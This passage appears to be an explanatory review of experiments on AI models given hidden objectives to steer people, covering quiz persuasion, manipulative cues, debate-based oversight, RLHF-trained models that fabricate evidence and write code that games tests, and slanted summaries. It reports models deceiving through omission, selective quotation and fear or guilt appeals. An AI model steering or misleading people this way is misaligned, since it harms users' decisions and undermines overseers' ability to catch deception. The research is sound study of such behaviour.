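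When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.67% of the time with Claude and 35.36% of the time with a human. Allowing for the margin of error, the gap is roughly 6 to 15 percentage points. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the rates were 88.61% with Claude and 85.13% with a human.

### Why 45.67% is not the steering effect

The 45.67% compliance rate includes wrong answers that people would have given without Claude, so it isn't the share of answers that Claude changed. People who took the quiz alone got 29.8% of the questions wrong. Someone who already believed the wrong answer counts as having complied when Claude argued for it, even if she ignored everything it wrote. So does someone who guessed that answer, which happens half the time when guessing between two answers.

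The steering effect is the drop in accuracy relative to the solo group, which answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell by 15.1 percentage points to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer, and by 7.8 points to 62.4% when human persuaders did. Claude lowered accuracy almost twice as much as the human persuaders, although its compliance rate was only about 1.3 times as high.

The compliance and accuracy figures also aren't entirely consistent. When a persuader argues for the right answer, the two rates should match, but the paper reports 88.61% compliance and 82.4% accuracy for Claude. The forecasting questions may explain the gap, since nobody could be sure of their answers at the time. The comparison with the solo group is more reliable because it uses accuracy for both groups.

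In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese company's model, Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People gave the wrong answer 42.2% of the time when DeepSeek argued for it, slightly less often than with Claude. Comparing these raw error rates is misleading because the new quiz was easier, and people working alone got only 24.7% wrong. DeepSeek therefore raised the error rate by 17.5 percentage points, slightly more than Claude did. Because the questions differed, the results don't establish which model was more persuasive.

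Honest persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 points when Claude argued for the right answer and by 8.3 points when DeepSeek did. These gains are smaller than the losses from misleading persuasion, but people who already get 70% right can gain only 30 points and can lose up to 70. Claude's honest arguments closed about 41% of the gap to a perfect score, while its misleading ones removed about 22% of the correct answers people would otherwise have given. Relative to how far accuracy could move in each direction, Claude was better at helping than at misleading, which makes sense if the truth is easier to argue for.

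Claude may owe some of its lead over the human persuaders to effort. It wrote about 70 words per chat on average, and they wrote about 14. The researchers also found that Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "definitely", and that people complied more with persuaders who used such words. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and they warn that the words may stand in for some other feature of Claude's writing. In the follow-up, DeepSeek used even more of these words than Claude, but its overall compliance rate was about the same as the human persuaders'. (The follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so this comparison uses those from the first study and only the types of question that both quizzes contained.)

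### Influence that faded over ten questions

The compliance rate for Claude started about 13 points above the rate for human persuaders on the first question, then fell by about a point with each further question. On that trend, its lead was about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, which would leave it level with the humans by the end. The human persuaders' influence stayed roughly constant.

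Most of the decline came from questions on which the models argued for the wrong answer. On those questions, compliance with Claude fell by 1.58 points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the last. When Claude argued for the right answer, the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

People seem to have learned to distrust the models after catching them out. Liu and colleagues looked for moments when a model argued for the wrong answer and the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right one. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% before such moments to 60.5% afterwards, while compliance with human persuaders hardly changed after similar moments, from 60.0% to 59.1%. The people who had these moments may have known more or trusted less to begin with, but that should have lowered compliance with human persuaders too. The models' phrasing was also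 more repetitive than the humans', which may also have contributed to the drop.

This is encouraging, but the quiz gave people unusually good opportunities to learn. Their partner argued for the wrong answer about half the time, often on questions people already knew something about. A model that favours one supplier in a single purchasing decision may never make a mistake that the manager can recognise.

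### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

Many of the decisions that people discuss with a chatbot have no right answer, unlike quiz questions. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied such decisions in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. All of them used Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025.

Participants in the policy studies gave their opinion of a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the UK, between a steady fund and a riskier one. In the health studies, they chose between two fictional supplements, such as a sleep tablet that worked within 20 minutes for most users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning, and a slower one with few side effects. Participants recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about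 the topic, and then recorded it again.

About a third of participants served as the control group and read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges. Gemini had a hidden objective to promote one side. In the "explicit steering" condition, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative cues. In the "non-explicit" condition, they gave it only the objective and told it not to deceive the participant.

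The main results are odds ratios. Among people who initially favoured the fund that Gemini was told to argue against, 327 switched to the other fund under explicit steering and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327 divided by 175, or about 1.87. In the card group, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were about 0.54. Dividing the first unrounded odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that Gemini and the cards did equally well, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the cards did better.

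In one group 65% of people switched, and in the other 35% did. People in the first group were therefore about 1.9 times as likely to switch, a difference of 30 percentage points. The odds ratio of 3.44 is larger because it compares odds, not probabilities, so it does not mean that people were 3.44 times as likely to switch.

The next table gives the odds ratios for all three topics. The first number in each cell is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. "Switched sides" covers people who started against the position that Gemini or the cards favoured. "Strengthened view" covers people who started neutral or in favour and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

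| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Strengthened view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed some of their bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini changed people's beliefs more than their behaviour. In finance, 62% of participants in the explicit steering group put some of their bonus into the strategy they had chosen, compared with 52% in the card group. The effect on policy donations and all four effects on health behaviour were too small to distinguish from chance.

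One of the health results went the other way. Under non-explicit steering, 50% of those who were neutral or already leaned toward the promoted supplement strengthened their view, compared with 58% in the card group. This difference (the ratio of 0.73) is statistically significant, so Gemini was less persuasive here than a set of one-sided reviews. The experiment had no group that received no persuasion, so it can't show whether talking to Gemini put people off the supplement.

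Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, making the conversation dull. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Under non-explicit steering, they rated its knowledge 2.78 out of 5 in health and 4.06 in finance, and found it more repetitive in health. The researchers also note that the cards worked unusually well in health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

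Differences in how well the cards worked seem to explain much of the variation in odds ratios between topics. Under explicit steering, Gemini did best in health, where 59% of people strengthened their view, compared with 56% in public policy and 49% in finance. With the cards, the figures were 58%, 47% and 17%, so Gemini's odds ratio was close to 1 in health and large in finance. The gap between those ratios partly reflects the difference between the two sets of cards, so it doesn't by itself show that people resist AI advice about supplements but not about funds.

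Results also varied by country, and Indian participants differed most. They were more likely than British and American participants to commit to an action on health and policy, even though fewer had strengthened their views. A developer that tested only in the UK and the US would have missed this.

### More manipulative cues, similar results

The researchers also measured Gemini's propensity to manipulate, meaning how often it used manipulative cues. They had another language model check Gemini's messages in the policy conversations for eight such cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of messages under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group. Both rates more than doubled when the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated ones, so simulations may exaggerate how often a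 model uses such cues with people.

These percentages are rough. The checking model's labels matched expert labels on about 95% of clear examples, but matched human labels on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. The difference between the two conditions is more reliable than either percentage because the same model checked both.

In the policy studies, explicit steering produced more than three times as many cues as non-explicit steering but changed about as many minds, which suggests that the cues were not what persuaded people. Among participants who started on the other side, about 49% switched under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering. The shares who strengthened their view were 56% and 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Explicit steering did have a detectable advantage on some measures in finance and health, but the researchers did not count cues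 there.

The researchers also tested whether particular cues were associated with changes of mind. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations that attacked an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the media. It is unclear what caused what, since Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and did not correct it for the number of cues they tested.

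The researchers conclude that developers need to measure propensity and efficacy separately. The results suggest that giving a model a side to argue for may matter more than telling it to manipulate. Both versions of Gemini argued for one side and could do so through selective emphasis, which was not among the eight cues.

### Harmful and helpful objectives

In these studies the promoted side was not necessarily bad for anyone. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden objectives that worked against the person with ones meant to help. The 1,035 participants, in the UK and the US, each chose an everyday question to discuss with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The topics included money, work, privacy, health and relationships.

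If someone told the chatbot she felt lonely, a harmful version might encourage her to rely on it for company, while a prosocial version would encourage her to seek support from people she knew. Other harmful versions pushed spending, overwork or the sharing of personal data. Two control versions had no hidden objective. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted shifts toward the hidden objective as positive.

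The harmful versions moved people by about 10 points on average. The prosocial versions had no detectable effect, with averages of −2.8 and −0.4, and the control versions, which had no hidden objective, averaged 1.4. The paper's overall average of 5.8 points with a hidden objective combines the harmful and prosocial versions, so it understates the effect of the harmful ones. Ten points is modest compared with the variation between individuals, as the standard deviation within each group was over 20.

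This doesn't show that a harmful aim makes a model more persuasive. Shen and colleagues point out that people may already have agreed with the prosocial position, leaving little room to move further toward it. Someone who rates their agreement that friends matter more than chatbots at 85 out of 100 can rise by only 15 points but fall by 85. GPT-4o does seem to have tried in both the prosocial and harmful versions, since human raters who read a small sample of the conversations gave it high scores for pursuing its hidden objective in each. The quiz results also fit the explanation that people had less room to move in one direction. Claude had a larger effect when it argued for the wrong answer, but that effect was a smaller share of the possible change.

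Half of the versions also had access to the participant's background, values and personality scores. This made no detectable difference to how far people moved, which suggests that a chatbot does not need a detailed profile of someone to steer them in a short conversation.

Some of the paper's other figures look more alarming than they are. Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but this counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden objective. A repeat with 115 participants and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced an average of 15.8 points, which the researchers take as evidence that their findings extend to other models. But the similar average doesn't show that Gemini steered people as effectively, and each of the six groups had only about 19 people. The paper also describes participants with a harmful chatbot as twice as likely to move toward the harmful belief,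 but this is based on an odds ratio of 2.01, so the difference in likelihood was smaller.

Shen and colleagues also found it hard to predict influence from tactics. They tried several existing methods for detecting manipulation in text, and none correlated well with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that read each conversation and predicted the person's final rating did better. The best of them, GPT-4o, achieved a correlation of 0.46 between predicted and actual changes, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. They also note that in an earlier trial of financial and emotional choices, a hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as one combined with psychological tactics.

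### Why the numbers cannot be averaged

| Study and model | Hidden objective | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Argue for the wrong quiz answer | People answering alone | Accuracy of 55.1%, compared with 70.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 | Argue for the wrong quiz answer | People answering alone | Accuracy of 57.8%, compared with 75.3% |
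| Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | Promote one of two funds, using manipulative cues | People reading one-sided cards | 65% of opponents switched sides, compared with 35% |
| Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | Promote one of two supplements, using manipulative cues | People reading one-sided cards | 55% of opponents switched sides, compared with 46% |
| Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o | Move a belief in a harmful direction | People talking to GPT-4o without a hidden objective | Average shift of about 10 points out of 100, compared with about 1 |

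The last result uses a different unit from the others, and no formula can convert between them. If 100 people each move from 60 to 70 on a belief scale, the average shift is 10 points and nobody has changed sides. If ten people move from 0 to 100 and the other 90 don't move, the average shift is the same, but ten people have reversed their view. For a decision like the manager's, the second outcome is much worse, because she has to choose one supplier.

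Gemini's 30-point advantage in finance and the 29-point fall in the fund experiment were measured differently, so their similarity doesn't mean that one confirms the other. The fund experiment's control group had no advice, whereas the Google DeepMind studies compared Gemini with cards that already pushed people in the same direction. Gemini's effect would probably have been larger if measured against people who had read nothing. Its figure also covers only people who started on the other side, while the fund experiment's covers everyone, including investors who would have picked the worse provider anyway.

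The studies also differed in which models they used and what participants expected. Gemini 3 Pro, which is more than a year newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a larger effect in finance, but the task changed along with the model, so the result isn't evidence that newer models steer people better. Liu and colleagues warned quiz takers that their partner might be unhelpful, while participants in the finance studies thought they were trying out an investment platform.

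Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems because the task and the measure stay the same. Such comparisons support the findings that Claude misled quiz takers more than paid human persuaders did, and that tripling the manipulative cues in policy conversations made no detectable difference. To compare models across studies, researchers would need to give them the same task and include a group that gets no advice. They would also need to publish the number of people behind each result, as Akbulut and colleagues did, so that others could convert odds ratios to percentages.

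## What changes when people cannot read all the material?

Liu and colleagues' quiz takers sometimes caught Claude misleading them because they already knew the answer. The purchasing manager can't rely on prior knowledge to catch misleading claims about a file she hasn't read.

A model that reads the file for her can distort it in several ways. The table shows what she would find if she compared a few sentences from the summary with the file.

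| What the model does | Example in the supplier summary | What a spot check would show |
|---|---|---|
| Misstates | It reports that B passed its audit | The audit contradicts the sentence |
| Frames | It calls missing a third of delivery dates "some delays" | The records look worse than the phrase suggests, but the phrase isn't false |
| Selects | It quotes two satisfied customers and none of the unhappy ones | Both quotations are accurate |
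| Reorders | It puts B's price first and the delays halfway down | Every sentence is accurate |
| Omits | It leaves out the failed audit | Nothing, because there is no sentence to check |

A spot check tests sentences that are in the summary, so it works best against false statements. Suppose one of the summary's 20 sentences is false. If the manager checks three at random, she has a 15% chance of picking the false one, and if she checks all 20, she will find it. But if the model has instead left out the audit, checking all 20 sentences won't reveal the omission.

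The buyer can check whether the model left something out by asking about it. If she asks whether supplier B has failed any safety audits, the model has to disclose the failed audit, dodge the question or write something false. But she has to think of the question first, and even a careful buyer who routinely asks about audits and late deliveries could still miss a problem that isn't on any checklist.

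### One adviser and an unread story

Researchers have built experiments around this gap to study how people could supervise AI models that know more than they do. In a consultancy test, one adviser, who may be honest or dishonest, tries to persuade a judge who cannot read the source text that a particular answer is correct. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran the test with human advisers, many of them from New York University's debate team, and with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

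They used questions about science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. The questions were hard to answer from a quick look: most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got them wrong, while people with unlimited time got them right. Because the stories were fiction, judges could almost never work out the answer from general knowledge. A session went like this:

1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, and states how likely each one seems.
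2. The researchers assign the consultant one of the answers at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time.
3. The consultant makes a case in up to 1,500 characters. Up to 500 of these can be quotations from the story, which the software marks as genuine.
4. The judge replies with questions or objections and gives new probabilities.
5. The two continue until the judge decides to stop, and the judge's last probabilities count as the verdict.

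Dishonest human consultants deceived judges in 40% of sessions, so judges were right in the other 60%, which is no worse than guessing between two answers. Judges were right in 74% of all sessions with human consultants, which implies that they were right nearly 90% of the time when the consultant was honest. Dishonest consultants therefore did no visible harm compared with having no adviser, but they did a lot compared with having an honest one, even though judges knew that their consultant might be lying.

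Judges were also overconfident. Michael and colleagues scored each verdict as the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, one who puts 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.3. With human consultants the average score was −1.24, so judges would have scored better by answering 50% at the start. Most of the shortfall comes from the penalty, which was between 0.15 and 0.2 for a session of average length. But even without it, judges would have scored no better than 50% answers would, because although they were usually right, they were too often confident when they were wrong.

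The pattern reversed when GPT-4 was the consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 lied so clumsily that judges could tell which answer to avoid, but when it was honest they had no lie to detect and remained doubtful. It also quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human consultants did, and about a quarter of what it quoted had already been quoted. Michael and colleagues add that they may not have refined its instructions enough to bring out its ability to deceive.

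That result didn't last long. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the test with GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of the model. They had it write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a copy of the model rated most persuasive, rather than its first attempt. Their human judges did worse when this consultant argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. In separate tests with AI judges, the judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. The extra persuasiveness helped the consultant more when it argued for the wrong answer, perhaps because it was already good at arguing for right ones.

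### Why silence tells the judge so little

Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts from human judges in their final test. Judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies. The researchers read the transcripts and the judges' explanations to find out why, and a single mistake could have several causes. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 14%, the judge went along with the consultant without any plausible evidence. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had found the same leading cause with human consultants, where judges failed to get key evidence in 52% of their mistakes.

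Telling people to be more sceptical might help those who trust too easily, like the participants in Anthropic's experiment who accepted advice without question. It would do less for a judge who is already suspicious, asks for contrary evidence and doesn't get it. Excessive trust was probably rarer among these judges than among ordinary chatbot users, because the researchers had trained them and selected them partly for the quality of their explanations.

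Khan and colleagues describe why the suspicious judge gets stuck. If the consultant produces no contrary evidence, either the consultant is honest and there is none, or the consultant is dishonest and is hiding it. A little probability shows how much the judge can learn from this. Suppose that half of all consultants are honest, that an honest one never has contrary evidence to show, and that a dishonest one manages to hide it with probability c. After seeing no contrary evidence, the judge should believe that the consultant is honest with probability

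1 / (1 + c).

If dishonest consultants slip up half the time, c is 0.5 and the judge can be 67% sure that a silent consultant is honest. If they never slip up, c is 1 and the probability is 50%, the same as at the start. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when advisers are better at concealment. A model that always found the damaging page and left it out would write a summary that looked just like an honest summary of a file with no such page.

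The formula makes the judge's task look easier than it is because it assumes that honest consultants have no unfavorable evidence to disclose. Most real files contain some evidence against every option, so a manager should worry more about a summary that lists no drawbacks than about one that lists a few. A model with a hidden objective could avoid this suspicion by including minor complaints about B, such as the "some delays" in the original example.

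In a survey partway through the project, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. When Khan and colleagues took the quotations away in a test with AI judges, accuracy fell, because an adviser whose claims can't be checked against the text can invent a different story. But verified quotations guard only against misstatement. The dishonest consultants who fooled judges often did so by quoting real passages and leaving out the ones that would have proved them wrong.

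### Adding an adviser for the other side

Both studies also tested debate, in which a second adviser who has read the same story argues for the other answer. This addresses omission, because an adviser arguing for supplier A would bring up B's failed audit as the best argument for A. The manager wouldn't need to know about the audit beforehand or think to ask about it.

An opponent also makes the absence of damaging evidence more informative. Suppose a dishonest consultant never slips up, but the opponent finds the hidden evidence 80% of the time. The evidence then stays hidden only 20% of the time, so c falls from 1 to 0.2. If nothing damaging has come out by the end, the judge can be 83% sure that the consultant is honest, up from 50%.

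In Michael and colleagues' study, where the advisers were people, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds, 2.7 on average instead of 4, and judges saw less of the story. Khan and colleagues found a similar gap with AI advisers, 88% in debates and 78% in consultancies. In their tests with AI judges, more persuasive advisers made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies.

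However, the opponent has to be good enough to find the evidence. When GPT-4 played both sides in 2023, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so the researchers detected no benefit from adding a second adviser. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest adviser chose poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the matter. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. For example, a gradual decline in quality across 300 delivery records is harder to show with a quotation than a failed audit.

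Judges can also end a debate too early to benefit from having two opposing sides. In Michael and colleagues' study, in a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

Both experiments had an advantage because the researchers made sure one adviser always argued for the correct answer. A company that has told its chatbot to favour supplier B has no reason to provide an adviser to argue against B. If the manager asked the same chatbot to argue for A, its hidden objective could shape that argument too, and both arguments might leave out the audit. She would do better to give the file to a model from another company, provided it was capable enough to find the audit and nobody had told it to favour B.

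### Claims people already have views about

People deciding about their health usually have opinions already, unlike judges of an unfamiliar story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested consultancy and debate on factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, given relevant sources to cite. Each judge marked a claim true or false, went through three rounds with one adviser (consultancy) or two (debate), and answered again.

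Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single consultant, accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%, because the consultant had two large effects that cancelled out in the average. The table splits the 448 consultancy sessions by what the judge first believed and which answer the consultant argued for.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
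|---|---|---:|---:|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Across the combined rows, the share of judges who were right rose from about 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from about 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. Over half of the judges who started out right and then heard the consultant argue for the wrong answer ended up wrong.

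Not all of that is persuasion. About 10% of the judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer even though their consultant agreed with them. Comparing the first two rows accounts for this. Among judges who started out right, 40 percentage points fewer were right at the end with a misleading consultant than with an honest one.

Judges with mainstream views were easier to mislead. Among judges who started out right, 39.5% of those with mainstream views stayed right against a misleading consultant, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. An honest consultant corrected sceptics nearly as often as mainstream judges (72.1% and 77.5%, each from only about 40 sessions), so stubbornness alone doesn't explain the difference.

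Debate brings omitted evidence into the open, but its benefit also depended on who was judging. For mainstream judges, final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics, it was 4.7 points higher, a gap that chance could explain.

The advisers rarely told stories or tried to build rapport. Rahman and colleagues had two language models label the tactics in each session, and citing evidence that conflicted with the other view was the most common tactic for both honest and misleading advisers. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that manipulative cues such as appeals to fear and guilt explained little. Such cues may be unnecessary when a model can choose which studies a person hears about.

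### Misleading answers that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the adviser to argue for a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) left that instruction out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training chatbots. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model to produce outputs that score well. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, this process rewards convincing answers whether or not they are right.

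Wen and colleagues had Llama 2, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, pick one of two answers to a question and argue for it. The questions were of the same kind that Michael and colleagues used. They trained one version of the model on judgements collected in Khan and colleagues' project and another on general ratings of chatbots from a public website. They also trained a separate model to write computer programs. Instead of using human raters for this model, they automatically rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because programmers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

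The researchers then hired people to judge outputs from before and after the training. Unlike the judges in consultancy, these evaluators had the source text, but only three minutes to use it. At an ordinary reading speed, they could have read perhaps a fifth of it, so their position was close to that of the manager with one afternoon to read her file. The programmers hired to judge code had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

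| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, judgements from Khan and colleagues' project | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved more of the outputs, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more often correct. In the condition with a 58.5% error rate, people would have judged more accurately by ignoring the model's argument and tossing a coin. The evaluators were still making an effort. They used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

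The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the original model's, and its invented evidence was easier to believe. One evaluator cited economic statistics that the model had fabricated as a reason for agreeing with it. Both models also picked out real fragments of the text that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could fool even people who checked the text. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tended to write. When the researchers rewarded a model for correct outputs instead of approval, it misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from rewarding approval rather than from training in general.

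This isn't covert steering, because nobody chose which answer the model should favor. A model trained this way would argue convincingly for whichever supplier it happened to pick. But a company adding a hidden objective may be starting with a model that already makes wrong answers look right. Developers could miss the problem too, because they usually look at a few examples to see whether a model has improved, and the same arguments can persuade them. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and developers have since changed their training methods, so the error rates show what approval training did then and can't be used as estimates for current chatbots.

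### Slanted summaries

More recent studies examine the summaries that people now see on shopping sites and search pages, rather than advisers and stories. None of the four described here gave a model a hidden objective, so they show how often ordinary summaries distort a text or how slanted summaries affect readers, but not how well a model can slant a summary when instructed to.

Ordinary AI summaries sometimes distort the original text. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four small or older models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 media interviews. Another model labelled each text and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. In 5.94%, the summary matched the opening of the text noticeably better than the middle, so a reader would have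 learned less about what came later.

Most of the changes were mild, such as a positive review becoming a neutral summary. No model turned positive into negative, or the reverse, in more than 4% of its summaries. But if about a fifth of summaries shift in tone without anyone asking, one slanted summary is weak evidence of a hidden objective. A consistent slant toward the same supplier across many files would be much stronger evidence.

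That version of the paper had no human participants. A later version, which the researchers presented in December 2025, added a test with 70 people. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading positive AI summaries and 52.3% of the time after reading the original reviews, a gap of 31 percentage points. But the test compared AI summaries with full reviews, not with summaries written by people. Any short summary might sell a product better than a long review that includes complaints. The products may also have been good, so buying them was not necessarily a mistake.

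In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, a much larger experiment, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four public issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had none. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and support for policies closer to its position. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened the effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy support.

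*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people see the source as well as the summary. Its 278 participants imagined buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. They read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, then whichever of the two they hadn't seen. After each step they rated the product on a five-point scale. The researchers edited real Amazon summaries by hand into positive and negative versions. A camera's autofocus, for example, was fast in one version and slow in the other, so the experiment tested misstatement more than omission.

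Summaries moved people's attitude by about 0.9 points on average when read before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when read afterwards. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. The researchers estimate that a negative summary read first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3, possibly because many people already liked the product after reading the seller's description. A model instructed to favour supplier B might therefore achieve more by criticising supplier A than by praising B.

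The reviews could undo much of this. When a summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews moved people's ratings about twice as far as the summary did. But the survey had only four reviews and showed them to every participant. The manager would have to decide to open the file and then find the right page among several hundred.

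## How often do people notice the steering?

Two experiments recorded both what people chose and whether they noticed a push. In the larger one, 22% of people reported bias when a chatbot promoted certain books, and 15% did when the researchers had also told the chatbot to hide its intent. In the smaller one, between 8% and 29% of people who had talked to a manipulative agent mentioned signs of influence. Most people in both experiments reported nothing, but these figures depend heavily on how the researchers asked.

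### Asking without giving the game away

Researchers can count how many people mention the steering without being asked. If the manager writes on a feedback form that the summary seemed oddly favorable to supplier B, she almost certainly noticed something, because nobody suggested it to her. But she may notice and not bother to mention it, so counting unprompted comments tends to miss some people who noticed.

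More people think about the model's purpose when they are asked an open question about it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* asked participants to describe in their own words what the assistant had been trying to achieve, before revealing its hidden incentive. The question does not suggest that the assistant had a bad aim. Free-text answers are hard to score, though, and the study used these only for exploratory analysis.

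A direct question, such as whether the model favoured one supplier, gets a clear answer from everyone but also hints that the model may have been biased. Someone who never thought about bias may then go back over the conversation, find a sentence that seems to fit and answer yes. Asking people to rate their suspicion, as Anthropic did in 2024, gives the same hint but can distinguish faint doubt from near certainty.

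When people say they noticed steering, researchers can check by asking which option the model was promoting. A manager who names the wrong supplier was suspicious but didn't notice the actual steering. With only two suppliers, she would guess correctly half the time, so this check works better when there are many options.

How often people report noticing also depends on when they are asked, because a question after the decision relies on memory and one during the conversation can put people on their guard. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of tools that warn people during a chat, separately measures whether people identify a suspicious message, whether they then choose the option the AI favoured, and whether they report afterwards that they were aware of manipulation. It separates the first two because a person can recognise a trick and still go along with it.

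### Why 30 out of 100 may mean nothing

The detection rate is the share of steered participants who report that the model was trying to influence them. The false alarm rate is the share of control participants who report the same thing, even though the model wasn't steering them. Suppose 100 managers read a steered summary, another 100 read an honest one, and 30 in the steered group say that the model was pushing them. If nobody in the honest group says so, the 30 probably noticed something real. If 30 in the honest group also say so, the answers don't distinguish the two groups, and perhaps nobody noticed anything.

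Most cases fall between these two, and a little algebra gives a rough correction. Let n be the share of steered people who really notice, and f the false alarm rate. If the people who don't notice say yes as often as the control group does, the detection rate r is

r = n + (1 − n) × f,

which gives

n = (r − f) / (1 − f).

Correcting a 30% detection rate for a 10% false alarm rate leaves about 22% of people who really noticed the steering. This assumes that steering doesn't change the false alarm rate, which may be wrong. A model that explains its advice very confidently might make people who haven't noticed the steering less suspicious than an ordinary model would.

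### 2,012 readers choose a book

The most detailed evidence comes from the online bookshop that Salvi and colleagues built. In January and February 2026 they recruited 2,012 people in the US who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid each person the retail price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

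A chatbot showed five books for each search of the catalogue, and the software randomly marked one of them as sponsored. Each participant's chatbot ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b).

The experiment had five groups of about 400 people each. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles at the top. Another used a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three groups, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books. In the "active persuasion" group, the chatbot kept the sponsorship secret but was not told to be subtle. In the "concealed" group, it was also told to hide its intent. In the "labelled" group, a message warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.

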